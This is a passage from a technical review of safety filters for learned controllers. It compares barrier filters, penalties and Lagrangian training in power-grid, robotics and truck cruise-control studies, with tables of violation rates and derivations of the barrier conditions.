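The other terms in the reward do impose finite penalties for low voltages, including a reward of −1,000 when any voltage is still below 0.95 more than four seconds after the fault clears. If B were infinite on the wrong side as well, the program could not compare two policies that both break a bound, because both would score minus infinity.

Vu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a standard benchmark grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. They report that the policy could adapt better to faults that had not occurred in training than a policy trained without the barrier term. This supports using the barrier term to shape training, but it does not establish a safety guarantee.

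### A penalty that looked safe in training

Tabas and Zhang compared a penalty with a set-based method on a simulated nine-bus grid with three generators, three uncontrolled loads and three controllable sources, such as batteries. Each generator's rotor angle had to stay within 0.1 radians of its nominal value. One policy used the gauge map to choose only actions that kept the grid inside a robust controlled-invariant set. The other had a penalty in its reward, and they tuned the penalty's weight by hand.

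Training lasted 200 runs of 5 seconds each, or about 17 minutes of simulated operation. The penalised policy broke the angle limit in early runs but stayed within it in later ones, so it appeared safe. In a later test where both policies started from the same state and faced the same disturbances, only the penalised policy broke the limit. Training had covered only a limited number of disturbance sequences.

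The comparison uses example runs and does not report how often the penalised policy violated the limits. Hand-tuning gave the penalty a reasonable chance, although a systematic search over λ might have found a better weight. The set-based policy had a larger advantage because the simulated grid appears to follow the same linear equations that Tabas and Zhang used to compute the safe set, and the loads stayed within the assumed bounds. Its success therefore follows from the proof, and the test provides no evidence about a grid that differs from the model.

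The set-based policy also cost less to run than the linear controller that defined its safe set. That comparison does not show how much performance the set-based policy gave up relative to the penalised policy.

### Filters that learn their own model

A filter without the true model faces a harder test. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, fit the filter's model to 10,000 recorded transitions under random actions. They add 32 nonlinear functions of the state to the state itself, forming a longer vector z that evolves approximately linearly:

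z(next) ≈ Az + Bu.

This Koopman model makes the barrier condition linear in the action even when the real system is nonlinear. The filter requires

h(predicted) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) + ρ,

with η = 0.9. The margin ρ covers 95 percent of the prediction errors in a separate set of 2,000 transitions, so even under the same conditions about one step in 20 has a larger error. The policy that the filter later supervises also visits different states from the random actions, which makes the true coverage uncertain.

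The baselines were an unprotected policy, a policy with a penalty and a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier. All used the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. The table gives the percentage of steps that broke the limit, with the reward per run in brackets.

| Simulated task | No protection | Penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 23.0 (88.5) | 21.8 (54.4) | 20.4 (34.0) | 0 (88.6) |
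| Same cart following a path | 35.0 (95.6) | 18.3 (89.3) | 33.2 (20.8) | 0 (97.0) |
| Quadrotor hovering | 0.6 (196.0) | 0.3 (195.3) | 0.5 (196.3) | 0.4 (195.5) |
| Quadrotor following a path | 12.5 (195.8) | 0.7 (192.7) | 1.5 (194.3) | 0.4 (170.6) |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | 77.8 (3,803) | 13.1 (2,826) | 3.3 (2,801) | 37.0 (2,607) |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 97.9 (7,741) | 97.8 (7,267) | 97.7 (6,781) | 82.8 (2,290) |

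The filter failed on the last two tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah, which limited the robot's forward speed. A foot hitting the ground changes the speed abruptly, which the linear model could not predict. The margin ρ was about 0.001 for the cart and the quadrotor, but 0.70 for Walker and 1.78 for HalfCheetah. With ρ this large, the condition often required more than the actuators could deliver, so the filter used slack and no longer enforced the limit. A designer can measure ρ before training and reject the filter if ρ is too large.

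Kushwaha and Biron also write that any action satisfies the condition once the robot is far enough over the limit to make the right side negative, but their formula implies otherwise. At Walker's lowest reported value, h = −7.81, the right side is −0.78 + 0.70 = −0.08, so the robot would have to lose almost all its excess speed in a single step. This again forces the filter to use slack.

In a single training run with a tighter condition (η = 0.7), the filter changed 85 percent of Walker's actions. The policy's violation rate fell to 6.7 percent, but its average reward fell to about 26, and it did not learn to walk properly.

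The zero violations on the cart tasks also need checking. The cart had to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, so the smaller of its two margins could never exceed 0.2 metres. Yet the paper gives a minimum h of 1.94 for balancing and 1.81 for path following, which suggests that the filter used a different limit or scale. The paper's separate measure of safety cost also reverses the ranking. For balancing, the cost was 9.6 both with the filter and without protection, against 3.2 for the penalty and 1.7 for the multiplier. The two safety measures also disagree for the filter on Walker and HalfCheetah, so the methods may not have been compared on equal terms.

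The penalty was not a strong baseline because its weight was 1 on every task. Running fast earned the unprotected HalfCheetah a reward of almost 8 per step, so a penalty of 1 had little effect, as in the plant example with a small λ. A fairer test would have tried many weights and compared the methods at the same reward.

### Run-time override against a multiplier

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared an override with Lagrangian training, using the same safety test for both. The policies kept an unstable system near its balance point while updating the controls as rarely as possible, choosing both the action and the time until the next update.

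Before each action, a linear model predicts the system's angle at the next update. If the angle would exceed a trigger value, the override replaces the action with that of a standard linear controller and uses the shortest update interval. In the Lagrangian version, the same prediction only adds a penalty to the reward, and the policy's action still goes ahead. The multiplier's budget of 0.01 allows the prediction to exceed the trigger in 1 percent of steps.

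The table gives averages over three training runs. "Best" is the saved version of the policy with the highest reward per step, and "final" is the version at the end of training.

| Simulated system | Steps beyond the trigger with the multiplier, best (%) | Same, final (%) | Update interval with the multiplier, best (s) | Update interval with the override, best (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0 | 43.5 | 0.304 | 0.385 |
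| Cart and pole | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.308 |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 35.4 | 59.4 | 0.188 | 0.281 |

The quadrotor result is about 35 times the multiplier's budget. Lagrangian training therefore failed to meet even its average limit, a different problem from meeting an average limit with occasional violations. The multiplier's settings may be partly responsible. Haroon and colleagues report one budget and one step size, and they took the weight on long intervals from tests of the override method.

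A "violation" in this test can also be mild. The quadrotor's trigger is at 9.6 degrees, but a run ends in failure only beyond 30 degrees, so the policy could spend a third of its time beyond the trigger and still fly.

Haroon and colleagues' theorem does not prove their claim that the override's violation rate is zero "by construction". It shows only that a weighted sum of squares of the state variables does not grow under the backup controller in the linear model, and they acknowledge that one variable can still grow for a while. The override also checks the next angle without checking the speed. If a pendulum is at 8.5 degrees, just below the 8.6-degree trigger, and moving outward at 29 degrees a second, it would reach about 9.7 degrees within the shortest update interval even under full opposing torque.

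The override's model came from the simulated system's own equations, which gave it an advantage over a filter on a real machine. But Haroon and colleagues also tested it on a cart-pole system whose mass was 30 percent lower than the model assumed. The override intervened in 13.9 percent of steps and the average update interval fell by 37 percent, but every run finished safely.

On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, neither method had any violations, and their intervals were almost equal at about 0.3 seconds. This experiment used soft actor-critic instead of the deep Q-network used in the other tests, so the choice of learning algorithm may explain much of the earlier difference. The theorem did not cover the backup controller at the chosen update interval, and neither method had a guarantee.

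### When barrier filters also break limits

A barrier filter performed badly in a comparison by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. They trained each method five times on four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of violations.

| Method | Cart and pole | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
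| No protection | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Penalty based on a Lyapunov function | 19 | 20 | 8,391 | 2,082 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Switch to a safe controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Gradual blend with a safe controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A barrier filter has no violations when the assumptions of its theorem hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in these tests. For example, the model may have been inaccurate, h may have been invalid, or the actuators may have had too little power. On the four-legged robot, the policy with the barrier filter had about nine times as many violations as the unprotected policy, so calling a method a barrier filter does not show that it is safe.

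The policy trained with the multiplier had more violations than the unprotected policy on three of the four tasks. It also earned almost no reward on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, which suggests that training failed altogether. These figures are weak evidence of what a well-trained constrained policy could achieve.

The switch and the blend both used a safe controller and an ellipsoidal safe set, which Cao and colleagues computed beforehand from a linear model. With Lagrangian training, the controller had to learn safety from violations. The results support using this prior knowledge when it is available, but they don't show which method would perform best if all had the same information.

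### When penalties suit the problem

Penalties do not require an equation for the system or a computed safe set. Vu and colleagues could use a detailed grid simulator without writing down how each action affects each voltage. Their grid has at least 20 state variables, an angle and a speed for each of the 10 generators, which is far too many for a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. The policy still makes mistakes during training, so critical infrastructure needs a simulator, and "no model" usually means only that the controller contains no explicit equations. If the simulator is wrong, the policy can learn actions that break a limit on the real plant, and a filter with a wrong model can allow such actions too.

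Penalties also scale well during operation, because the trained controller only has to evaluate the network. It solves no optimisation problem at each time step, so there is no risk of a quadratic program having no solution. Doing without a filter can improve safety as well as speed. In the Walker results, the multiplier had a much lower violation rate than a filter whose model could not predict the robot's steps.

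Some limits apply to averages. Su and colleagues, in the review of power systems discussed earlier, accept such constraints for planning and load scheduling. Suppose a pump may use an average of at most 10 kilowatts over a day. A filter that capped its power at 10 kilowatts at all times would stop it from using 20 kilowatts for half the day and none for the other half, although that schedule meets the limit. Constrained training can apply the limit to the daily average directly, so the controller can learn to use more power when electricity is cheap.

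### Using training and filtering together

A designer can combine the two methods, using each for the limits it suits. In the tank with the 5-metre limit, a filter can cap the inflow while a Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the average number of pump starts within a maintenance budget. If λ is wrong, the pump wears out sooner, but the filter still keeps the level below 5 metres as long as its own assumptions hold, because it blocks forbidden inflows whatever the value of λ.

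Penalizing forbidden proposals or interventions can also train the policy to rely less on the filter, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Like the plant's warning level, these penalties give the program frequent data without an accident. Haroon and colleagues subtract 100 from the reward whenever the override acts. Kushwaha and Biron add the squared shortfall in the barrier condition to the policy's training loss. On the cart's path-following task, their filter eventually changed only about 0.02 percent of actions.

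This combination also passes the filter's errors on to the policy. On HalfCheetah, the filter used slack and did not hold the speed limit, but the penalty discouraged fast running. The reward was 70 percent lower than the unprotected policy's, and 82.8 percent of steps still broke the limit.

Cao and colleagues' blend avoids an abrupt switch between the policy and the safe controller. It sends the actuators

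u = (1 − w)uₚ + w·u_safe,

where uₚ is the policy's proposal and u_safe is the safe controller's action. Let m be the remaining margin, scaled to 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. The weight is

w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (eᵖ − 1),

and training adjusts p along with the policy. Halfway to the edge, the safe controller has a weight of 38 percent when p = 1 and less than 1 percent when p = 10. Because w changes gradually, the policy receives a gradient until the safe controller takes over completely, and its random exploration shrinks as it approaches the edge.

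At the edge of the safe region, w = 1, so only the safe controller acts. In continuous time, Nagumo's condition then keeps the system inside. A controller that acts in steps could still cross the edge between samples, especially with a large p. At p = 25, the maximum that Cao and colleagues allow, the safe controller's weight is only 8 percent when a tenth of the margin remains. They also tested the blend on a real cart balancing a pole. A small onboard computer updated the action 50 times a second while a workstation trained the policy. In three runs, the policy improved without the cart and pole leaving the safe region, and it relied less on the safe controller over time.

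## Power grids

A power grid has many controllers acting on one network, unlike a cart balancing a pole, where one controller measures the cart's whole state. Most grid controllers measure only the voltage and current at their own terminals, so a barrier filter must either gather data from the whole network very quickly or rely on local measurements.

### Limits and time scales

| Quantity | Example of a limit | Typical time to act after a disturbance |
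|---|---|---|
| Inverter current | 1.2 times the rated current | milliseconds or less |
| Frequency | 0.5 hertz either side of nominal | a few seconds |
| Voltage at a bus | 5 percent either side of nominal | a fraction of a second to minutes |
| Power flow on a line | the line's thermal rating | minutes |

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) gives the bands for frequency and voltage. If either leaves its band, protective relays may disconnect equipment, and the disconnections can spread into a blackout.

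Frequency reflects the balance between generation and demand. When a power station trips, the remaining generators supply the missing power from the kinetic energy of their rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026), primary control then stops the fall within seconds, secondary control restores the nominal frequency over tens of seconds to minutes, and a slower redispatch replenishes the reserves. The frequency also differs from place to place during such an event. After a generation outage in Europe in December 2004, frequency measurements in Switzerland and Greece swung in opposite directions.

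Primary control usually follows a droop rule, which raises a generator's power in proportion to the fall in frequency. The rule makes the frequency settle, but it does not guarantee that the frequency stays within a given band while settling.

Inverters make a stricter rule practical because an engineer can program a nonlinear one, such as a barrier filter, without rebuilding the machine. A conventional generator changes its output by changing the flow of steam or water to a turbine, whereas an inverter uses electronic switching controlled by software. *Grid-following* inverters measure the grid's voltage and inject power in step with it, while *grid-forming* inverters create their own voltage. Dall'Anese and colleagues note that operators have kept inverters out of secondary control and dispatch, partly because the inverters' behaviour is often unknown.

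Inverters' semiconductors overheat quickly, so an inverter typically tolerates 1.2 to 2 times its rated current, while a conventional generator can supply 5 to 7 times, according to Rathnayake and Geng (2026), in *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting*. Inverters also have no heavy rotors, so the grid frequency falls faster as they replace generators.

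### Keeping frequency within a band

Suppose a shortfall of 1,000 megawatts makes a grid's frequency fall by 1 hertz a second. A power station delivering 200 megawatts trips, and the frequency starts to fall at 0.2 hertz a second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches the limit of 0.5 hertz below nominal after 2.5 seconds.

A large battery inverter can inject extra power z, in megawatts. If f is the deviation from nominal in hertz, the margin is h = f + 0.5. With α = 0.5 per second, the barrier condition is

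(z − 200)/1,000 ≥ −0.5(f + 0.5).

The inverter need not act until the frequency is 0.1 hertz below nominal. After that it must add 50 megawatts for each further 0.1 hertz drop, up to its full 200 megawatts at the frequency limit. As the generators raise their output, the inverter can reduce its own.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, extend this idea to a transmission network with many grid-following inverters. Each inverter already follows a conventional droop rule, and the filter adds a correction to its power. In their simplified linear model, the frequency at an inverter is a weighted average of the frequencies of the generators. Let ω now list the frequency deviations at the inverters and z their corrections. Then

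ω̇ = r + Γz,

where r is the rate of change without corrections, and the matrix Γ describes how each inverter's extra power affects the frequency at every other. The ideal filter solves the quadratic program

minimise ½zᵀΓz subject to −α(ω − ωₘᵢₙ) ≤ r + Γz ≤ α(ωₘₐₓ − ω).

If the inverters have unlimited power, this program always has a solution, and the frequency at every inverter stays within the band.

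Nobody could run the ideal filter in practice. To calculate r, a central computer would need data on every load and on the angle, speed and turbine power of every generator. It would then have to send each inverter its correction before the frequency moved much further. In the 200-megawatt example, the frequency falls another 0.02 hertz during a 0.1-second delay.

### A filter that uses only local measurements

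An inverter does not need to calculate r, because it can estimate ω̇ from its own terminals. That rate already includes the effects of every load, generator and other inverter. Each inverter i therefore calculates how much room it has under the two conditions,

s_low = ω̇ᵢ + α(ωᵢ − ωₘᵢₙ) and s_high = α(ωₘₐₓ − ωᵢ) − ω̇ᵢ,

and adjusts its correction according to

ε żᵢ = −zᵢ + max(0, zᵢ − k s_low) − max(0, −zᵢ − k s_high).

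Here k is a gain and ε is a time constant. While an inverter supplies extra power during a drop in frequency, the rule reduces to ε żᵢ = −k s_low. The correction grows while the condition fails and shrinks toward zero when the condition holds with a margin, stopping at zero.

If the rest of the grid did not change, the corrections would converge to a solution of the network-wide program. The cost ½zᵀΓz makes this possible because each inverter's optimal correction then equals the multiplier on its own frequency condition, which the inverter can adjust without needing the other inverters' multipliers.

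In the example with one inverter, take k = 1,000 megawatts per hertz per second and ε = 0.01 seconds. If the condition suddenly requires 100 megawatts, the inverter supplies 95 percent of it within 0.03 seconds.

The grid does not stand still, so the local filter always lags a little behind the ideal one. For small enough ε, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on the distance between the states that the two filters produce. When both start from the same state, it has the form

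distance ≤ C e^(ζT) [ε(E₀ + c₁v) + c₂e].

E₀ is the initial error in the corrections, v bounds how fast the loads and the grid's state change, e is the largest effect of measurement errors, and T is the total time for which the ideal filter intervenes. The other constants depend on the grid and the filter's settings. A smaller ε shrinks the part of the bound due to lag, but the part due to measurement error remains. The bound assumes that loads change continuously, so it must be recalculated from the new conditions after a sudden jump.

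The distance multiplied by a known constant bounds how far the frequency can leave its band. This bound grows exponentially with T, so it is more useful for comparing sources of error than for predicting an overshoot in hertz. The local filter guarantees only that any excursion is bounded, whereas the ideal filter enforces the band as a hard constraint.

### When the inverters run out of power

A solar plant already delivering all its available power cannot increase its output when the grid frequency falls. A plant can respond only if its operator has held some output back, which costs revenue whenever the sun is shining.

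Suppose the battery inverter in the example can add only 150 megawatts and reaches this maximum when the frequency is 0.4 hertz below nominal. The frequency then keeps falling at 0.05 hertz a second and reaches the limit 2 seconds later, unless the generators respond in time. The barrier h = f + 0.5 is therefore valid only for disturbances that the inverters have enough power to offset.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese cap each inverter's correction at that inverter's maximum. If the network-wide program included the power limits, other inverters could make up for one at its maximum, but the local filters do not coordinate in this way. The paper adds a term to the error bound proportional to the power removed by the cap, but this does not restore the guarantee.

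### The 39-bus simulation

The design uses the simplified linear model, so Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese tested it on a much more detailed one. They modified a standard 39-bus, 60-hertz test grid by putting inverters at five of its generator buses, leaving five conventional generators. The simulation included electromagnetic transients in the lines and machines, as well as each inverter's internal control loops and frequency estimator.

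A quarter of a second into the run, the load rose suddenly by 300, 150 and 75 megawatts at three buses. The filters had to keep the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of nominal, much tighter than the usual 0.5. Several inverters' frequencies fell below this band with droop control alone, but all stayed inside it with the filters. The corrections also reduced the fall in frequency at the conventional generators, where the filters impose no limit. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese repeated the test with seven inverters and three generators and again saw no breach.

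They then limited the inverters' power. Two inverters reached their maximum, and the frequency at one of them fell below the band.

The filter also had to be very fast. Breaches appeared only when ε exceeded about 0.012 seconds, which is less than one 60-hertz cycle, and they grew as ε increased. They appeared at smaller values of ε in the detailed model than in the simplified one, so an engineer who relied on the simplified model alone could make the filter too slow. In these tests, the estimator for the rate of change had a time constant even shorter than ε. On a real grid, noise and distorted waveforms are likely to make such a fast estimate less accurate. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese leave sampling and delays to future work.

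The simulation supports the design for sudden load increases of this size. It tested a conventional controller, and the published comparison does not include a learned one.

### Limiting the current of a grid-forming inverter

A grid-forming inverter is designed to hold its voltage steady, so a short circuit nearby makes it deliver a very large current. Manufacturers already use several kinds of limiter to restrict this current. Rathnayake and Geng explain that limiters which cap the current reference are accurate but can disturb the inverter's voltage control and its recovery after the fault. Limiters that imitate an extra impedance preserve voltage control better but generally cannot guarantee a maximum current.

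Their filter uses the barrier function

h = I² − ‖i‖²,

where i is the inverter's current, written as a vector with two components, and I is the limit. The inverter's command v sets the voltage on one side of a small inductor, and the voltage on the other side is v_c. The difference between them drives the current, so v appears in the first derivative of h. If R and L are the resistance and inductance of this output filter and ω_b is the grid's base frequency in radians per second, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −ch becomes

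i·v ≤ i·v_c + R‖i‖² + cLh/(2ω_b).

If the controller's command violates this inequality, the one-line projection formula removes just enough of v's component along the current to satisfy it, so the inverter doesn't need a solver.

The theorem places no limit on the voltage that the inverter can produce. But v = v_c always satisfies the inequality, so an allowed command exists whenever the inverter can match the voltage on the far side of the inductor.

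If the current starts within the limit, it stays there. The proof covers any controller whose output is a locally Lipschitz function of the state, and the designer does not need to know the grid's impedance or a bound on its voltage. A neural network that meets this condition could therefore serve as the controller, but Rathnayake and Geng tested only two conventional designs. The proof assumes that the inverter's terminals follow the voltage command instantly and that its direct-current supply is constant.

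### What happens to the voltage during a fault

Rathnayake and Geng designed one of the two simulated controllers to suppress grid disturbances, and the other was a standard proportional-integral controller. In the simulation, a short circuit on all three phases lasted from 2 to 4 seconds. Both controllers exceeded the limit of 1.2 times the rated current unless the filter was on. With the filter, both temporarily lost control of the voltage, but Rathnayake and Geng's controller regained it faster.

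The closer a fault is, the more an inverter must lower its voltage to stay within its current limit. With the simulated line and zero voltage at its far end, an inverter needs a steady current of about 0.92 times its rating to hold full voltage. That is below the limit, so the filter has to act mainly during the sudden changes. If the fault were halfway along the line, full voltage would require 2.1 times the rated current. The inverter could then hold only about 56 percent of its normal voltage while the fault lasted, with any controller.

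The simulation set c to a billion per second, which lets the current approach the limit almost unchecked and then stops it. A digital controller could not use this value, because under the rule αT ≤ 1 from the tank example it would have to update every nanosecond. The rule is only a guide here because h is curved, but a controller that updates 10,000 times a second would need c to be nearer 10,000 per second. The simulation used an accurate solver for continuous equations, so it does not show how far a sampled version would exceed the limit.

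### Filters for a full grid model

The frequency filter's simplified model leaves out voltage. In a detailed model, rotor speeds and controller settings follow differential equations, but bus voltages are algebraic variables that must satisfy the power balance at every instant. Many earlier barrier designs eliminated the algebraic equations to simplify the problem, which also removed the voltages that operators want to limit.

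Albustami and colleagues keep both kinds of equation. They calculate how the voltages must change to maintain the power balance when a generator's state changes, which gives the derivative of any voltage limit. Their filter adjusts the reference signals that operators send to the generators' voltage regulators and governors. These signals pass through several stages of control before they affect the grid, so in a test system with four generators, the relative degree is 3 for frequency and 4 for voltage. An inverter's power affects the rate of change of frequency almost at once, so the frequency filter for inverters needs only one derivative.

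A high-order barrier with r stages has a gain γ for each stage. If the quadratic program uses at most ξ of slack, h can fall as low as

−ξ/(γ₁γ₂ ⋯ γᵣ).

The slack is divided by the product of the four gains, so it shrinks by a factor of 16 if each gain is 2 and grows by a factor of 16 if each is 0.5. Cautious gains therefore make the safe set more sensitive to slack. The error from holding actions between samples is divided by the same product and grows in proportion to the sampling interval.

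Each extra derivative of the barrier function h introduces another derivative of the loads, so the filter needs estimates of how fast the loads change. Its proof also assumes that the loads and several of their derivatives vary continuously. The sudden loss of a power station violates this assumption, though a drifting forecast error can satisfy it. After such a jump, the proof applies again only if every stage of the barrier is still nonnegative. The proof also does not cover the moments when a controller reaches a built-in limiter or switches mode.

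Before deployment, a separate program calculates a set that contains every state the filtered grid could reach over a chosen period. If this set includes no unsafe state, the grid is safe for that period under the assumed disturbances. If it includes one, the result is inconclusive, because the set can also contain states the grid cannot reach. Albustami and colleagues report certificates of this kind for the four-generator system and a 39-bus grid under forecast errors. The filtered controllers were conventional models of regulators, governors and stabilisers.

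### Microgrids

A microgrid is a small network of generators, batteries and loads that can run separately from the main grid. It is small enough that researchers can compute safe sets for it, but in *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids*, Kundu, Geng and colleagues (2019) still split the network into subsystems to certify that voltages stay within their limits during transients. Their algorithms compute control policies that use local data or data from neighbouring subsystems.

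An inverter's local safety certificate relies on assumptions about its neighbours. If every inverter keeps its own voltage within limits, its effect on the next one is also limited, so these assumptions are met. If one inverter fails, the proofs for its neighbours may no longer hold.

Kundu and Kalsi (2020), in *Transient Safety Filter Design for Grid-Forming Inverters*, place a filter between the set-points from a higher-level controller and each inverter's own control loop. A sum-of-squares program computes state-dependent bounds on the safe commands in advance, and checking a command against them takes little computation. The filter would suit a learned policy that chooses set-points, but the paper's numerical results do not include a test of one.

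*Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies local barriers to voltages and currents in direct-current microgrids, again with a conventional controller. The paper models some cyberattacks as impulses that push the microgrid away from equilibrium. A barrier condition cannot stop an impulse that carries the state straight over a limit, though it can drive the state back afterwards. It also cannot help if an attacker changes the command after the filter has sent it.

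### Learned controllers with barrier corrections

Researchers have combined barriers with learned grid controllers, but with weaker proofs. Albustami and colleagues describe an earlier design for keeping generators synchronised after a disturbance. A reinforcement learning policy outputs an action, and a neural barrier certificate corrects it to keep frequency and voltage within limits. The designers checked the certificate only empirically.

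Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese cite AdapSafe2 (Wan and Sun, 2025), a learned frequency controller for grids with several control areas. It adds barrier-based corrections to cope with changing conditions and an uncertain model. Other researchers trained voltage-control policies with constraints on expected costs, which makes the limits soft.

Su and colleagues group barrier functions with penalties and Lagrange multipliers as methods that cannot guarantee that a controller stays within a limit. This description applies to the load-shedding policy of Vu and colleagues, but not to a filter that checks each action. Tabas and Zhang showed that a learned policy can have a hard guarantee for a linear grid model.

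Albustami and colleagues explicitly allow the controller beneath their filter to be a learned policy, as long as the policy's output does not jump. The filter's conditions would stay the same, but the advance calculation of reachable states would have to include the neural network, and the operator would have to repeat that calculation after each retraining.

### Line flows and a changing network

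Line limits suit slower controllers because a conductor takes time to heat up. In a simple linear model, the flow on a line changes by a fixed share of any change in power at a bus. Suppose a line carries 480 megawatts, its limit is 500, and 40 percent of any extra output from a battery flows along it. If a learned policy's action would raise the battery's output by 100 megawatts, the line would carry 520. A filter that projects the action onto the safe set reduces the increase to 50 megawatts, which brings the line to its limit of 500.

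The 40 percent share depends on which other lines are in service. If a parallel line trips and the share rises to 70 percent, a filter that still uses 40 percent will allow the same 50 megawatts when the line carries 480 megawatts, and the flow will reach 515. The filter needs the new network data before its next decision. Su and colleagues list topology changes among the main unsolved problems for safe reinforcement learning in power systems.

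The local frequency filter depends less on the network because it measures the result of every change, but the limit on its gains still depends on the grid. Its error bounds require the largest eigenvalue of K^½ΓK^½ to be below 2, where K contains the inverters' gains. For the single battery inverter, the gain k must be less than twice the power that changes the frequency by 1 hertz a second. With that power at 1,000 megawatts, k must be below 2,000. If conventional generators shut down and that power falls to 450 megawatts, the limit drops to 900. The proof then no longer covers a gain of 1,000, although the filter may still work.

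Designers face a similar choice about how much a filter should rely on communication. The full-model filter of Albustami and colleagues can protect voltages and frequencies together, but it needs estimates of the grid's state and loads. Local filters keep working when a data link fails, but an inverter that has run out of power cannot request support from another.

### Benchmarks and tests on hardware

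Published results are hard to compare, even when they use the same network, because the tasks differ. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese used a modified 39-bus grid with sudden load increases and a frequency band of 0.07 hertz. Vu and colleagues used a 39-bus grid to test voltage recovery after faults, and Albustami and colleagues used one with gradual forecast errors.

Standard benchmarks for the formal verification of power systems cover transient stability, bus voltages and the region from which a grid returns to equilibrium. According to Albustami and colleagues, the earlier verification studies did not include a real-time safety filter in the loop. A shared benchmark for filtered learned controllers would also need to specify the disturbances, available headroom, measurement errors and communication delays. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese have published their models and data, which could serve as a starting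 point.

Engineers usually test a new grid controller with hardware in the loop before any field trial. They connect the real control device to a computer that simulates the grid in real time, which exposes problems with sampling, delay and processor speed. A limited search of preprints found no hardware-in-the-loop or field test of a barrier filter on a power grid. Such tests may exist in other publications or inside companies. Su and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for power systems has rarely taken place in real environments, and mainly in low-risk ones such as building energy management.

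## Road vehicles

A car has far fewer state variables than a power grid, and its most important safety limit is the distance to the vehicle in front, which a radar can measure. But that distance also depends on the driver ahead, whom the safety filter cannot control.

### Cruise control within comfort limits

In their 2017 study of adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use the distance rule from the 2014 paper. It requires the distance to the car in front, in metres, to be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second. At a chosen speed of 22 m/s, the minimum distance is 39.6 metres, so a driver who catches up with a car travelling at 10 m/s cannot maintain both the chosen speed and the required distance. The quadratic program gives priority to the distance because it allows slack only in the speed condition.

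If the wheel force is unlimited, h = D − 1.8v is a valid barrier function, where D is the distance to the car ahead and v is the following car's speed. It is no longer valid if braking is limited to 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², for comfort. Suppose a car at 22 m/s is 39.6 metres behind one travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The following car satisfies the rule h ≥ 0, but it takes 4.9 seconds to slow to 10 m/s. By then the distance has shrunk to 10 metres, and the rule requires 18.

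Ames and colleagues therefore use h = D − Δ. To find Δ, they assume that both cars brake as hard as their limits allow, and calculate

Δ = max over t of [C(t) + 1.8v(t)],

where C(t) is the amount by which the distance has shrunk after t seconds and v(t) is the following car's speed at that time. If D is at least Δ, the car can obey the headway rule without braking harder than 0.25 g.

The safe following distance depends heavily on how hard the car in front can brake. If both cars travel at 22 m/s and neither can brake harder than 0.25 g, 39.6 metres is enough. If the car in front can instead brake at 1 g, the formula gives 78 metres. The formula assumes that the following car reacts without delay.

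With this barrier function, the simulated car stayed within both the force limit and the headway rule. It approached its chosen speed more slowly and began braking earlier than it did with the version without force limits. Ames and colleagues also cite a conference paper in which these controllers ran on scale-model cars.

The paper treats lane keeping as a separate problem, for a car at constant speed. The car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre and accelerate sideways at no more than 0.3 g. The barrier function is based on the sideways stopping distance, and it allows a car at the centre of the lane to drift sideways at up to 2.3 m/s. The paper leaves to future work a filter that handles both problems. Such a filter would have to account for tyre grip, because hard braking leaves less of it for steering.

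### A truck that braked late

Alan and colleagues describe their 2022 experiments as the first test of a barrier filter on an automotive system. They used a heavy International ProStar+ truck without a trailer. Radio units on the truck and on the vehicle in front exchanged position, speed and acceleration data. An onboard computer calculated a target acceleration for the truck and converted it into engine and brake torques, while a human driver steered.

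The cruise controller was designed by hand to follow 25 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 16 m/s. The filter required a minimum distance that depended on both vehicles' speeds. This minimum was 21.5 metres when both travelled at 16 m/s and 2 metres when both stood still. The design assumed that the vehicle in front could brake at up to 10 m/s². To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues recorded one hard braking manoeuvre and replayed the data to the truck in each run.

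In the first simulation, the cruise controller alone broke the distance limit and the filtered version did not. On the real truck, both versions consistently broke it. The truck responded late to commands, and its acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 m/s². At 16 m/s, a truck travels 8 metres during a half-second delay. When Alan and colleagues added the measured error to the simulation, the filtered version broke the limit there too.

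They then added the input-to-state safety margin, assuming an error of up to 4.5 m/s². The redesigned filter lowers the highest acceleration it allows by ‖a‖/ε(h), where ‖a‖ measures how strongly the truck's acceleration affects h, and

ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh).

With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, this adds 3.2 m/s² of braking at 16 m/s when h is zero, but only 0.4 m/s² when h is 5 metres. The team tested nine settings three times each, and the table shows five of those settings.

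| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Lowest h the theorem allows (m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 | 22.09 | 25.43 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 | 1.02 | 4.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 | 0.35 | 4.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 | 0.78 | 4.34 |
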